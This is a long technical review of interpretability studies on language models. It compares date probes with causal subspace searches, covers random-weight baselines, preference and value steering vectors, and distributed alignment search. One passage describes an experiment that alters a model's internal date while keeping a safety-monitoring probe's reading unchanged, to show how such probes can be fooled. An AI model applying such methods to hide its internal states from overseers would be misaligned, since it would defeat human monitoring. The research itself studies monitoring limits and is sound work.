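In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compared what a probe can read with what a model needs. They asked models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% correctly. The probe predicts the sine and cosine of a date's angle on a circle representing the year, where December 31st and January 1st are neighbours. Its weights for the two predictions span a plane in the state space.

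The removals took place at layer 1 of the model's 26 layers, whereas the probe described in the paper's introduction was at layer 20. The layer 1 probe predicted the sine and cosine with an R² of 0.981, but removing its plane from the state lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Fadnavis and colleagues then trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer so that removing it would do as much damage as possible. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. In three other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, removing a trained subspace lowered accuracy from 44% to 0%, from 51% to 0% and from 51% to 6%.

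The paper concludes that the probe's plane contains readable date information that the model does not use, and that the trained subspace is the mediator. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Removing the subspaces found by two methods for erasing linearly readable date information did not lower accuracy either.

However, the probe was trained on 3,650 prompts that each paired one day of the year with one of ten templates, and not on the duration questions. The probe's plane held less than 0.2% of the state's squared length at every token of those questions. The model may therefore represent the dates in a duration question along other directions, which a probe trained on such questions might have found.

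### Why 88 degrees is the chance value

Fadnavis and colleagues emphasise that the probe's subspace and the trained subspace are about 88 degrees apart. This is an average of *principal angles*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the earlier pairs, until one subspace has no directions left. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

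If the rows of U and the rows of V are orthonormal bases for two subspaces, the singular values of UVᵀ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The sum of the squared cosines equals the sum of the squared entries of UVᵀ. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) divides this sum by the number of angles to get an overlap score that ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 1, when one contains the other.

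The value to expect by chance takes only a few steps to derive. Let both subspaces have k dimensions in a space of d dimensions, and let U be random. Because every orientation of U is equally likely, we can choose the first k coordinate axes as V. Each row of U is a random vector of length one, so its d squared entries add up to 1 and each of them averages 1/d. The matrix UVᵀ consists of the first k entries of each of the k rows, which makes k² entries in total. Therefore

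E[cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ] = k²/d

For Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304. With k = 4, the expected sum is 0.0069, or 0.0017 per angle, which corresponds to about 88 degrees. The measured average was 87.9 degrees. With k = 2, the formula and the measurement both give 88.3 degrees.

The angle therefore shows that the two subspaces are different, but not that the model keeps them separate, because almost any two small subspaces in a space this large would be at a similar angle. The same was true of the "what" and "when" directions in the monkey study by So and colleagues.

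The angle also does not predict the effect of removing a subspace. The four directions of greatest variance lie 86.7 degrees from the trained subspace, close to the chance value, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that removing a subspace has little effect if it overlaps little with the mediator, but the proof assumes that states vary equally in all directions. In their data, the average states for the 365 days varied mainly along about 12 directions. Most random subspaces barely overlap with those directions, so they are a weak comparison for a subspace that an optimiser could place anywhere.

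### Data covariance and output sensitivity

In general, a probe and a search for damage should find different directions, because the best linear probe doesn't depend on what the later layers do with the state. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the states, and let c list how strongly each entry of the state covaries with the date. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹c, which is determined by the states and dates alone.

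A search for the most damaging direction depends on those later layers. Let g be the gradient of the output, which lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the state. If states vary equally in all directions and the effects are small, the most damaging direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ, roughly the direction to which the output is most sensitive. In the four-unit network, the gradient is the readout (1, 0, 2, 0) for every state, while the smallest perfect probe is (½, ½, 0, 0).

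When states vary more in some directions than in others, the damage from removing a direction also depends on how much of the state lies along it. In the four-unit network, the most damaging direction to remove is (0.71, 0.44, 0.55, 0), the one whose removal reversed the choice. Only half of its squared length lies along unit 1, the mediator, and the rest lies along the unused copy and the dormant unit. Searching for the most damaging direction can therefore miss the mediator, even in a network this small.

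Fadnavis and colleagues tested the theory by computing gradients for 332 duration questions. The four leading gradient directions were 85.3 degrees from the trained subspace, only slightly closer than chance, and removing them lowered accuracy by 6 points. So sensitivity to small changes explains little of what the search found. The search's success seems to depend on how the model responds to removing a large part of the state.

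### Mediator or weak point

The paper calls its search distributed alignment search, but it removes a subspace, whereas the standard version, described in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), exchanges one between inputs. The paper also describes the training inconsistently. In its main text and pseudocode, training minimises the loss on the correct answer, which would make the removal harmless or even helpful. According to its list of symbols, training maximises that loss, and the results only make sense on this reading.

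A subspace found in this way could be the mediator, or it could be a *weak point*, a part of the state that later layers need to work normally on these questions, whether or not it carries the dates. For example, a computer can't do sums without its power cable, even though the cable doesn't carry the numbers.

Several of the paper's results suggest that removing the trained subspace disrupted the model more than erasing the dates alone would. The subspace contained about 19% of the state's length, compared with 4% for random subspaces, so removing it was a much larger disturbance. Removing all four dimensions raised the loss by 69 nats, which divides the probability of the correct answer by about 10³⁰. A model that had lost only the dates could still guess evenly among 365 possible durations, which would give a loss of about 6 nats. Removing the four directions one at a time raised the loss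 by only 1.2 nats in total. Fadnavis and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the directions cooperate, but it would also arise if later layers worked normally under small disturbances and failed under large ones.

The subspace also seems to follow the wording of the questions. It accounted for about 5% of the state's squared length at the names of months, but 13% at the space after a month's name and 11% at the final word "is". When the researchers decomposed the states into more interpretable features, those most aligned with the subspace responded to forms of "to be". The share of the state in the subspace carried no measurable information about the date. This is only weak evidence that the subspace doesn't represent dates, since points on a circle around zero can represent different dates while all having the same length. But removing the subspace also did less damage when the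 questions had a different form, lowering accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5% instead of to zero.

The search gave consistent results. Five runs from different starting points produced subspaces 12 to 34 degrees apart, and training on two separate halves of the questions produced subspaces less than 15 degrees apart. Subspaces chosen at random would be about 88 degrees apart. Removing the subspace also left most other abilities intact. Accuracy stayed at 100% on simple sums and counting, but it fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about how many items remain after some are removed. The subspace's directions were closest to the model's vectors for January, February and March, which suggests some connection with the calendar.

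These findings make it unlikely that the search found an arbitrary subspace or broke the whole model, but they don't show that the dates reach the answer through the subspace it found. The most damaging direction in the four-unit network is also unique, so repeated searches would find it even though it isn't the mediator. The search also trained only on duration questions, so it could have found a subspace where interference disrupts those questions but not other tasks, even if the dates don't pass through it.

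The agreement between runs is also limited. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the other models, the twelve-dimensional subspace did not contain the four-dimensional one, though it should have if four particular dimensions carried the dates. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.45, and containment would require 1. Removing the larger subspace also lowered accuracy less, by 35 points compared with 44 for the smaller one.

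The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. A separate method that estimates each attention component's contribution to the answer gave its highest score at layer 24 and a very low one at layer 1. A removal at layer 1 changes the input to every later layer, so it can disrupt the answer in many ways. Fadnavis and colleagues report an angle near 90 degrees at every layer, but they compared the probes from all 26 layers with the subspace trained at layer 1. They did not test whether a probe at layer 20, for example, would align with a subspace trained at that layer.

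Exchanging the subspace's contents between two questions with different dates would be a more direct test, because the answer should then change to fit the new date. The paper contains a related experiment, intended as a warning about using probes to monitor models for safety. The researchers pushed the contents of the trained subspace towards a date half a year away while adjusting the state to keep the probe's output at the original date. The contents moved by 71 days, and the probe was off by only 5.7 days. But the researchers measured the 71 days inside the subspace, not in the model's answers, and changing the contents of one subspace leaves a perpendicular one unaffected by construction. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model would have miscounted by 71 days while the probe's output stayed close to the original date.

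### Untrained networks and dead salmon

A probe can also succeed on a model that has learned nothing. Fadnavis and colleagues trained their date probe on copies of Pythia 1.4B from different stages of training. The probe's R² was 0.956 when the model's weights were still random and 0.998 at the end of training.

The high starting value can be explained at least partly by token identity, since each token has its own vector even in an untrained model, and a state can therefore still carry information about which month a prompt names. A probe that identified only the month and always predicted its midpoint would reach an R² of about 0.977, because no date is much more than two weeks from the midpoint of its month. This makes the probe on Gemma less impressive, as its R² of 0.981 at layer 1 is barely higher.

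*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such results call for a general change in method. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time ran many tests without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The paper recommends comparing each finding about a network with explicit alternative explanations, such as random weights.

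In one experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the states of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the states of a small Pythia model. Probes on the vectors that enter the first layer already reached an R² of about 0.45, and probes on the trained layers did only slightly better.

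Much of the information is already present in the words, and layers with random weights pass it on, so these results do not mean that trained networks lack it. The comparison measures how much information training has added, but it cannot show whether the model uses that information.

The paper extends its argument to interventions. Suppose two internal units both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One can explain the network's ordinary behaviour through the first unit, the second or both. The first two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other. But when the input is 0, forcing either unit to 1 changes the output, so the explanation must include both. The paper notes that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

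The date experiment used random subspaces to test whether removing any four dimensions would ruin the answers, but it did not test whether a search for damaging dimensions would succeed regardless of what they carried. Repeating the search only among directions along which the state does not vary with the date would test this. If accuracy still fell to zero, the original collapse would not be evidence that the trained subspace carries dates.

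## Steering language models along preference and value directions

A probe can recover a variable that a model never uses, and a search for damaging directions can find a subspace without showing what it represents. A partial remedy is to train a probe on a variable, steer the model along the probe's direction, and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model's preferences between tasks.

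They wanted to know whether language models have *evaluative representations*, which track how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is only descriptive. They were motivated partly by AI welfare, since some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad.

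### Fitting utilities to choices

The models saw two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and chose one to complete. From many such choices within a pool of 6,000 tasks, the researchers fitted a *utility* μ for each task, so that

P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time. A task whose utility is higher by 1 wins 84% of the time, and one whose utility is higher by 2 wins 98%.

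The researchers then showed the model each task by itself and recorded the state x at the token that closes the user's message. A linear probe predicts the utility as w · x + b, and they call w the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. On tasks from topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

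### Three criteria for an evaluative representation

Gilg and colleagues set three criteria for an evaluative representation. It has to predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, its response to a task has to change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along it has to change what the model chooses.

A probe could predict a model's choices accurately just by detecting what each task is about. If a model likes maths, a probe that only detects maths will predict many of its choices. To check for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector summarising its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the first. In an earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on a smaller text encoder reached a correlation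 of only 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma.

Testing the second criterion means keeping the task fixed and changing the context. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. The resulting changes in the probe's scores for tasks about the named subjects correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. They also gave Gemma ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task matching that interest showed the largest change among 50 tasks.

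For a harder test, they told the model to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, inserted a reply that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. Without the persona, Gemma's harmful replies scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones; with it, they scored 1.15 higher. On the text-encoder probe, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, so harmful replies still scored lower.

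This is good evidence that the preference vector responds to more than the content of the reply, but the contrast with the encoder is weaker than the change of sign suggests. The encoder's gap also shrank by about two-thirds, and in another test, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The sign change for harmful requests occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. The gap narrowed without changing sign at the end of the user's message and in Qwen.

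Transfer to the evil persona also seems to depend on details of the method. The assistant's probe predicted the persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243, even though those utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's. In the earlier report, which used a character with the same name and nearly the same description, the probe's correlation was −0.16.

For the third criterion, the researchers added the preference vector to the states at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They measured the steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the state. In Gemma, increasing the strength from −6% to +6% raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The test used 150 pairs of tasks. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are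 exploratory, but the effect is very large. It was about the same when one task was harmful and the other was not.

The same vector also worked under six other personas, where the probability rose from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. It could make the evil character choose a harmless task, which counts against the idea that the vector only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. For example, the vector might make a task more salient, and the model might choose whichever task stands out. Causing the model to choose a task is a coarse functional role that either salience or liking could fill.

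### Why steering first seemed weak

In the earlier report, steering moved choices by only about 17 percentage points on 300 pairs for which the model was already undecided. The report called its causal evidence weak. Its probe was about as accurate as the later report's, so better decoding does not explain the improvement in steering.

The main difference seems to be the layer. The earlier experiment used the direction from layer 31 of Gemma's 62. Gilg and colleagues later steered at 20 layers, each time using a probe trained on that layer. Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23, whereas the probe trained on layer 32 generalised best.

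An exchange experiment helps explain this. The researchers presented the same two tasks in both orders, then replaced the state at the end of the user's message in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Replacing it in layers 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices. Replacing it up to layer 24 or from layer 35 on had almost no effect, although a probe could still read the preference from the later layers.

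| Test on Gemma-3-27B | Layer | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting utilities | best at 32 | end of the user's message | correlation of 0.867 |
| Evil persona | 32 | end of the model's reply | gap of −4.52 becomes +1.15 |
| Steering | best at 23 | the two tasks | probability of 0.01 becomes 0.99 |
| Whole-state exchange | 28 to 34 | end of the user's message | more than half of choices reverse |

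Plausibly, the middle layers hold information about each task at that task's own tokens, and attention carries it to the end of the message, where later layers read the choice from it. Steering the task tokens at layer 31 would then mostly come too late to affect the choice. A result in the earlier report fits this account. When the model rated single tasks, steering the task's tokens at layer 31 had no noticeable effect, but steering the token just before the reply changed the ratings in two of three formats.

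The exchange also suggests what the state at the end of the message contains. In a smaller set of 200 cases, exchanging the state at all layers reversed 84% of choices. It still reversed 75% after the researchers renamed "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2", but only 31% when the altered run contained two unrelated tasks. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the state stores both the position of the preferred task and its identity. The evidence for identity is harder to interpret, because if a model prefers the same task in both orders, an imported state that encoded this task would preserve the choice rather than reverse it.

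So "the preference vector" refers to several vectors. The one that changed sign under the evil persona came from layer 32, and the one that controlled choices came from layer 23. Probes from layers 2 to 17 are nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59, and the directions stabilize only from about layer 26. A claim about a model's preference subspace is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a layer and a token position, though one subspace may still carry the preference within a given layer.

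### Removing the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique, even within a layer. When they deleted the preference vector from the state at every token, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering along the vector controls choices almost completely.

The two results are compatible. Suppose ten directions each contribute 1 to a score of 10 in favour of task A. Removing one leaves a score of 9, so the choice stays the same, but a push of −20 along that direction reverses it. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but a strong push can override the contributions that normally determine the choice. None of the three criteria measures how much an ordinary choice depends on the direction.

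The control produced a puzzling result: deleting a random direction changed more choices than deleting the preference vector, with agreement falling to between 75% and 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction may overlap with several directions the model uses. But in a space of 5,376 dimensions, a state's component along a random direction is typically only about 1.4% of the state's length, so the model would have to be very sensitive to small changes. They also note that deleting one dimension may be too small a test and that deleting a larger subspace could have more effect.

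The researchers also looked for further directions in the states at layer 32 by removing the preference vector, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating the process. Accuracy on familiar topics barely fell, but accuracy on new topics fell sharply after the first removal. This suggests that the later probes relied mainly on facts about particular topics. However, the second direction predicted the utilities of other personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. According to the paper, at least two dimensions are involved.

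The vector also depends on the training data. Leaving out one of the five sources of tasks rotated it by 16 to 45 degrees, although the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed. Probes trained on different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. Random directions typically have cosines within about 0.014 of zero, so the persona probes are related, but most of each vector is different. Gilg and colleagues warn against inferring that the personas use different features. Their caution is reasonable because a probe's weights depend on how the states vary as well as on where the preference lies.

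In Qwen, the preference was easier to decode than in Gemma but much harder to steer. At the layer where the probe was most accurate, steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at a similar strength. Steering vectors up to twice the length of the hidden state did not help much. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and Qwen routes different tokens through different groups of weights, which may make steering less effective. Still, the decoding results alone would have led a researcher to expect Qwen to be easier to steer.

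Training can also stop the vector from tracking the preference. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the original probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the new model's utilities. But on a smaller Llama model with eleven fine-tuned characters, the original model's probe predicted each character's utilities better than the original utilities did. A preference direction may remain predictive after some changes to a model's weights but not others.

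### The value of an option and the value of a course of action

"Value" can also mean how well things are going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They took the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule and subtracted the model's average state before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule from its average state after that point. The result at layer 21 is their *value axis*.

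Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that its partial solution to a maths problem would succeed. When asked whether the solution was incorrect, the steered model was less likely to answer "yes", so the vector wasn't just promoting the word "yes". Steering towards high value also made the model backtrack less on maths problems and write shorter code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

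The same axis did not control choices between options. Jiang and colleagues asked the model to pick a word from a list and steered the tokens of one of the words. The model picked that word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when the tokens were steered strongly in either direction. They also built a *boundary axis* from the same conversations by contrasting the paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback. Steering a word's tokens along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%.

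A training experiment supports the same conclusion. After the researchers trained 50 versions of the model to prefer particular words, the models chose those words 88% of the time, up from 27%. But the preferred word scored highest on the value axis in only 36% of trials, up from 21%, so the axis can account for little of the new preference. Jiang and colleagues interpret the value axis as tracking the model's confidence in its own course of action, and the boundary axis as tracking how good something is. Two roles both called "value" thus correspond to different directions, even in data from the same conversations.

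### Choices between points, pain and pleasure

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that number of points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would also cause pain, and others said that choosing 2 would also cause pleasure. A probe could separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the earliest layers. This is weak evidence that the model represents value, because the prompts contain different words and the probe could be detecting those.

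The researchers subtracted the average state for pain prompts from the average state for pleasure prompts to obtain a valence direction, then intervened at the last token. They measured the model's score for "2" minus its score for "3", which was 1.25 without intervention.

| Intervention | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
| Steering along the valence direction, layer 15 | −1.56 to +0.94 |
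| Steering the output of attention, layer 14 | −2.19 to +2.00 |
| Steering directly towards "2" and away from "3", layer 15 | −59.19 to +49.81 |
| Replacing the state with a pleasure or pain average, layer 15 | 0.00 |
| Removing the valence direction, layer 15 | −0.125 |

At layer 15, the strongest pushes lowered the probability of "2", relative to "3", from about 78% to 42% or raised it to 90%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and at layer 13 the effect was reversed. The direct push towards "2" confirms that the intervention works as intended. Pushes along random directions would have been a more useful comparison, since any very large disturbance might move the score by a point or two.

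The design also makes the valence direction hard to interpret. Pleasure was always attached to option 2 and pain to option 3, so the direction separates prompts that single out "2" from prompts that single out "3", as well as pleasure from pain. Steering along it might favour "2" only because of the option numbers. Swapping the options in half of the prompts would have distinguished the two explanations.

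Replacing the state and removing the direction both had little effect, which suggests that ordinary choices do not depend much on this direction at this position. That conclusion is uncertain because the reported minimum and maximum scores were identical in each test, so the score apparently did not vary between prompts. If the model favours "2" equally after pain and pleasure prompts, exchanging their states transfers no difference in that preference.

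### Do different vectors work equally well?

If the null-space argument of Venkatesh and Kurapath applies, each of these steering vectors is one of many that would have the same effect. They tested this prediction in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a trait such as formality, they computed a vector v by subtracting the average state for casual prompts from the average for formal ones. They added random perpendicular vectors to v and compared the texts that the original and altered vectors produced. They scored formality, politeness and humour using marker words and simple features of style.

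The scores differed little with ten random vectors per trait, with an average Cohen's d of 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. In another experiment, two methods of extracting a vector for the same trait gave vectors 71 to 123 degrees apart (cosines between −0.54 and +0.32), but these also led to similar scores.

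The perturbation experiment supports only the claim that a whole steering vector isn't unique. If the added vector has no effect, the part of v that steers the model is still present, as with the steering vectors for the four-unit network that differed only in unit 2. Showing that this active part isn't unique either would require a vector that steers equally well without it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath write that they scaled the added vector so that the altered vector was about as long as v. But adding a perpendicular vector always makes v longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the lengths can match only if the added vector is very short or the researchers also shrank v.

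The two-method experiment avoids the first of these objections because neither vector was made by adding noise to the other. But as in the perturbation experiment, a small Cohen's d does not establish equivalence. Testing for equivalence requires first specifying the largest difference that would be unimportant, then checking that the data exclude anything larger. That limit should depend on the size of the steering effect. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two vectors' effects is minor if v raises formality by a full standard deviation, but if v raises it by only 0.1, the same difference could mean that one vector works and the other does nothing.

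In further tests, some differences were larger, with Cohen's d reaching about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable scores for complex traits. But more variable scores would normally make d smaller, because d is the difference in means divided by the spread of the scores.

### Whether steering worked at all

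Similar scores for two steering vectors mean little unless both clearly beat no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, but their tables don't compare trait scores with and without steering. For formality, they varied the steering strength from 0 to 2 and found that the curves for the original and altered vectors stayed close, but the curves would also stay close if steering had no effect.

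One reason for doubt is that they report 95% to 100% of the original effect when steering with the random perpendicular vectors alone, without v. Under the linear approximation in their proof, this cannot be a real steering effect. A random vector and its negative are equally likely and would change the score by opposite amounts, so the average effect should be zero. More likely, the percentages compare raw scores, which were about the same whichever vector the model received. Random directions had no such effect in the preference experiment on Gemma.

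The added vectors did affect the models' next-token scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath used perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured how far the whole list of scores moved. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the list 85% to 105% as far as steering with v had. In Llama, it moved the list 54% to 84% as far.

The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector. The ratio of these changes in Qwen was 0.67 to 0.73, close to the value of about 0.71 (1/√2) expected from geometry alone. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the steering vector by its own length, while replacing v with an unrelated vector moves it by √2 times that length. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because v itself had a larger effect there than a random vector did.

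These problems don't undermine the null-space argument itself, and there is better evidence that different vectors can have similar average effects. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors extracted with seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types shifted behaviour as intended on average, and none was clearly best. The effects also varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of those intended. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore work on different samples, in which case they would not play quite the same role.

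## Exchanging learned subspaces between runs

A steering vector adds the same shift to every run. An exchange instead replaces part of the state with the value it had on another input, so a hypothesis about what that part represents predicts a particular answer for each pair of inputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the subspace so that exchanging it produces those answers.

### How the search works

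Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, here a program whose intermediate variables the researcher can set by hand. In their simplest example, the program copies an input p into a variable V₁ and an input q into V₂, then answers "true" if both are true. The researcher wants to know whether a network that gives the same answers contains anything that plays the role of V₁.

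To find out, we need a *base* input and a *source* input. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Running the program on the base with V₁ taken from the source gives "true". Exchanging whatever plays the role of V₁ in the network should then also give "true".

The example network has two units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its state is

h = p (0.94, 0.34) + q (−0.34, 0.94)

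and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The base state is (−0.34, 0.94). Giving unit 1 its source value of 0.60 raises the sum to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false", and unit 1 does not play the role of V₁. An exchange along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the answer becomes "true". Each unit holds a mixture of the two variables, so a search over single units would have missed both.

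In a language model nobody knows the right directions in advance, so DAS learns them. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Let P be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length one, and let h_b and h_s be the base and source states. The edited state is

h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ(h_s − h_b)

In h_new, the part inside the subspace comes from the source run and the rest comes from the base run. The model then continues from h_new. The training loss, usually cross-entropy, is the average of −log(probability of the program's answer). Gradient descent adjusts P over many pairs of inputs while the model's weights stay fixed. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of pairs on which the edited model gives the program's answer.

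A program with several variables needs several perpendicular subspaces. As Grant and colleagues describe it, the method also sets aside a remainder for activity unrelated to the program. The researcher normally has to try different values of k, the subspace size, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size along with the directions.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that computes whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their program first computes whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces that scored 100% on the training pairs, while the best match with individual neurons reached 73%. In the third layer, the score was no better than chance.

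According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the program and the network. But a perfect score may not settle what role a subspace plays. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. One subspace scored 100% when tested as the variable "the first word entails the second". Inside it, they found separate parts that scored up to 98% as the identities of the two words. The subspace apparently held the two words, and later layers could work out from them whether the first entails the second. The matching subspace in the other network did not split into parts like this.

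### Selecting one of two stated values

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) applied DAS to a simple kind of selection. For example, a prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. Probes could recover both colours from the model's state at the later mention. They hypothesised that a separate variable determines which context's colour the model outputs.

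The subspaces were trained so that importing their contents from a run about the painting would make the model output the painting's colour. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on new prompts, with the exchange at layer 34 of 36.

| Exchanged subspace | Share of outputs with the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference of means | 0.583 |
| Learned, 1 dimension | 0.883 |
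| Learned, 2 dimensions | 0.967 |
| Learned, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions | 1.000 |

Over three repetitions, a single random direction averaged 0.56, the difference of means 0.59, and a single learned direction 0.96. In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one learned direction was enough to reach a rate of 1.00, compared with baselines of 0.58 and 0.70.

The rate for random directions is surprisingly high, given that a random direction in a state with about 2,000 entries typically carries only about 2% of the length of the difference between two runs. Steele and colleagues think the painting's colour leaks through any direction, but the model may instead have often chosen this colour without any exchange. In a later test, random eight-dimensional subspaces had rates of only 0.28 to 0.38, even though a larger subspace should leak more, so the baseline seems to depend on the prompts. The learned subspaces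 clearly add something, but their margin over the baseline, about 40 percentage points, is a better measure of their effect than the 100% rate.

Random controls also varied widely when Steele and colleagues steered the model instead. Adding the difference-of-means vector gave a rate of 0.48. Twenty random vectors of the same length gave rates from 0.16 to 0.58 and averaged 0.40. At one layer, three random vectors gave rates from 0.02 to 0.57. A researcher who used only one of these three as a control could have concluded that the steering vector worked very well or that it did nothing, depending on the vector.

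### One subspace for several contexts

A painting is only one of the contexts that can give an object a second colour. Steele and colleagues trained eight-dimensional subspaces on one type of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied them unchanged to others, such as beliefs and the past. They summarised the results with a transfer index:

index = (rate on other types − random rate) / (rate on the trained type − random rate)

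The index averaged 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set beforehand, was 0.7, and single repetitions in Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly below it. Four dimensions did almost as well as eight. Subspaces trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, with rates of 0.81 to 0.90 compared with a random baseline of 0.27 to 0.33. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well.

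This is some of the better evidence for the reading across contexts, because it concerns what a subspace does and not only what one can decode from it. A subspace that just carried the word "green" from one run to another would transfer too, so Steele and colleagues used source prompts in which the painting had a different colour from the one in the base prompt. The model mostly switched to the painting's colour in the base prompt, and gave the source prompt's colour in at most 13% of cases. For paintings, at least, the subspace seems to select a context rather than supply a colour.

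### The value reported and the value used

In another experiment, the prompt gave only one colour and added a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it named.

| Model and trained subspace | Reported colour changes | Named person changes |
|---|---|---|
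| Qwen, trained on the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, trained on the person | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3, trained on the colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3, trained on the person | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The test did not work in Pythia because the model could not apply the rule. In the other two models the subspaces were close to perpendicular, but that alone means little in a space this large, as with the date probe and the subspace trained to do damage. The flip rates are more informative. In Qwen, one can change the colour the model reports without changing the person it infers from that colour, so the role "represents the cup's colour" is too broad to identify a single subspace.

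It is less certain whether the model normally keeps two separate copies of the colour. The loss rewarded each subspace for changing one answer, regardless of its effect on the other answer, so a third subspace might change both. The choice of layer may also matter. If the rule experiment used the same layers as the earlier tests, the exchange in Qwen took place just before the output, where a subspace could change the word "blue" with little processing left to affect anything else. In Falcon3, the earlier tests used layer 13 of 22, and the separation is much less clean.

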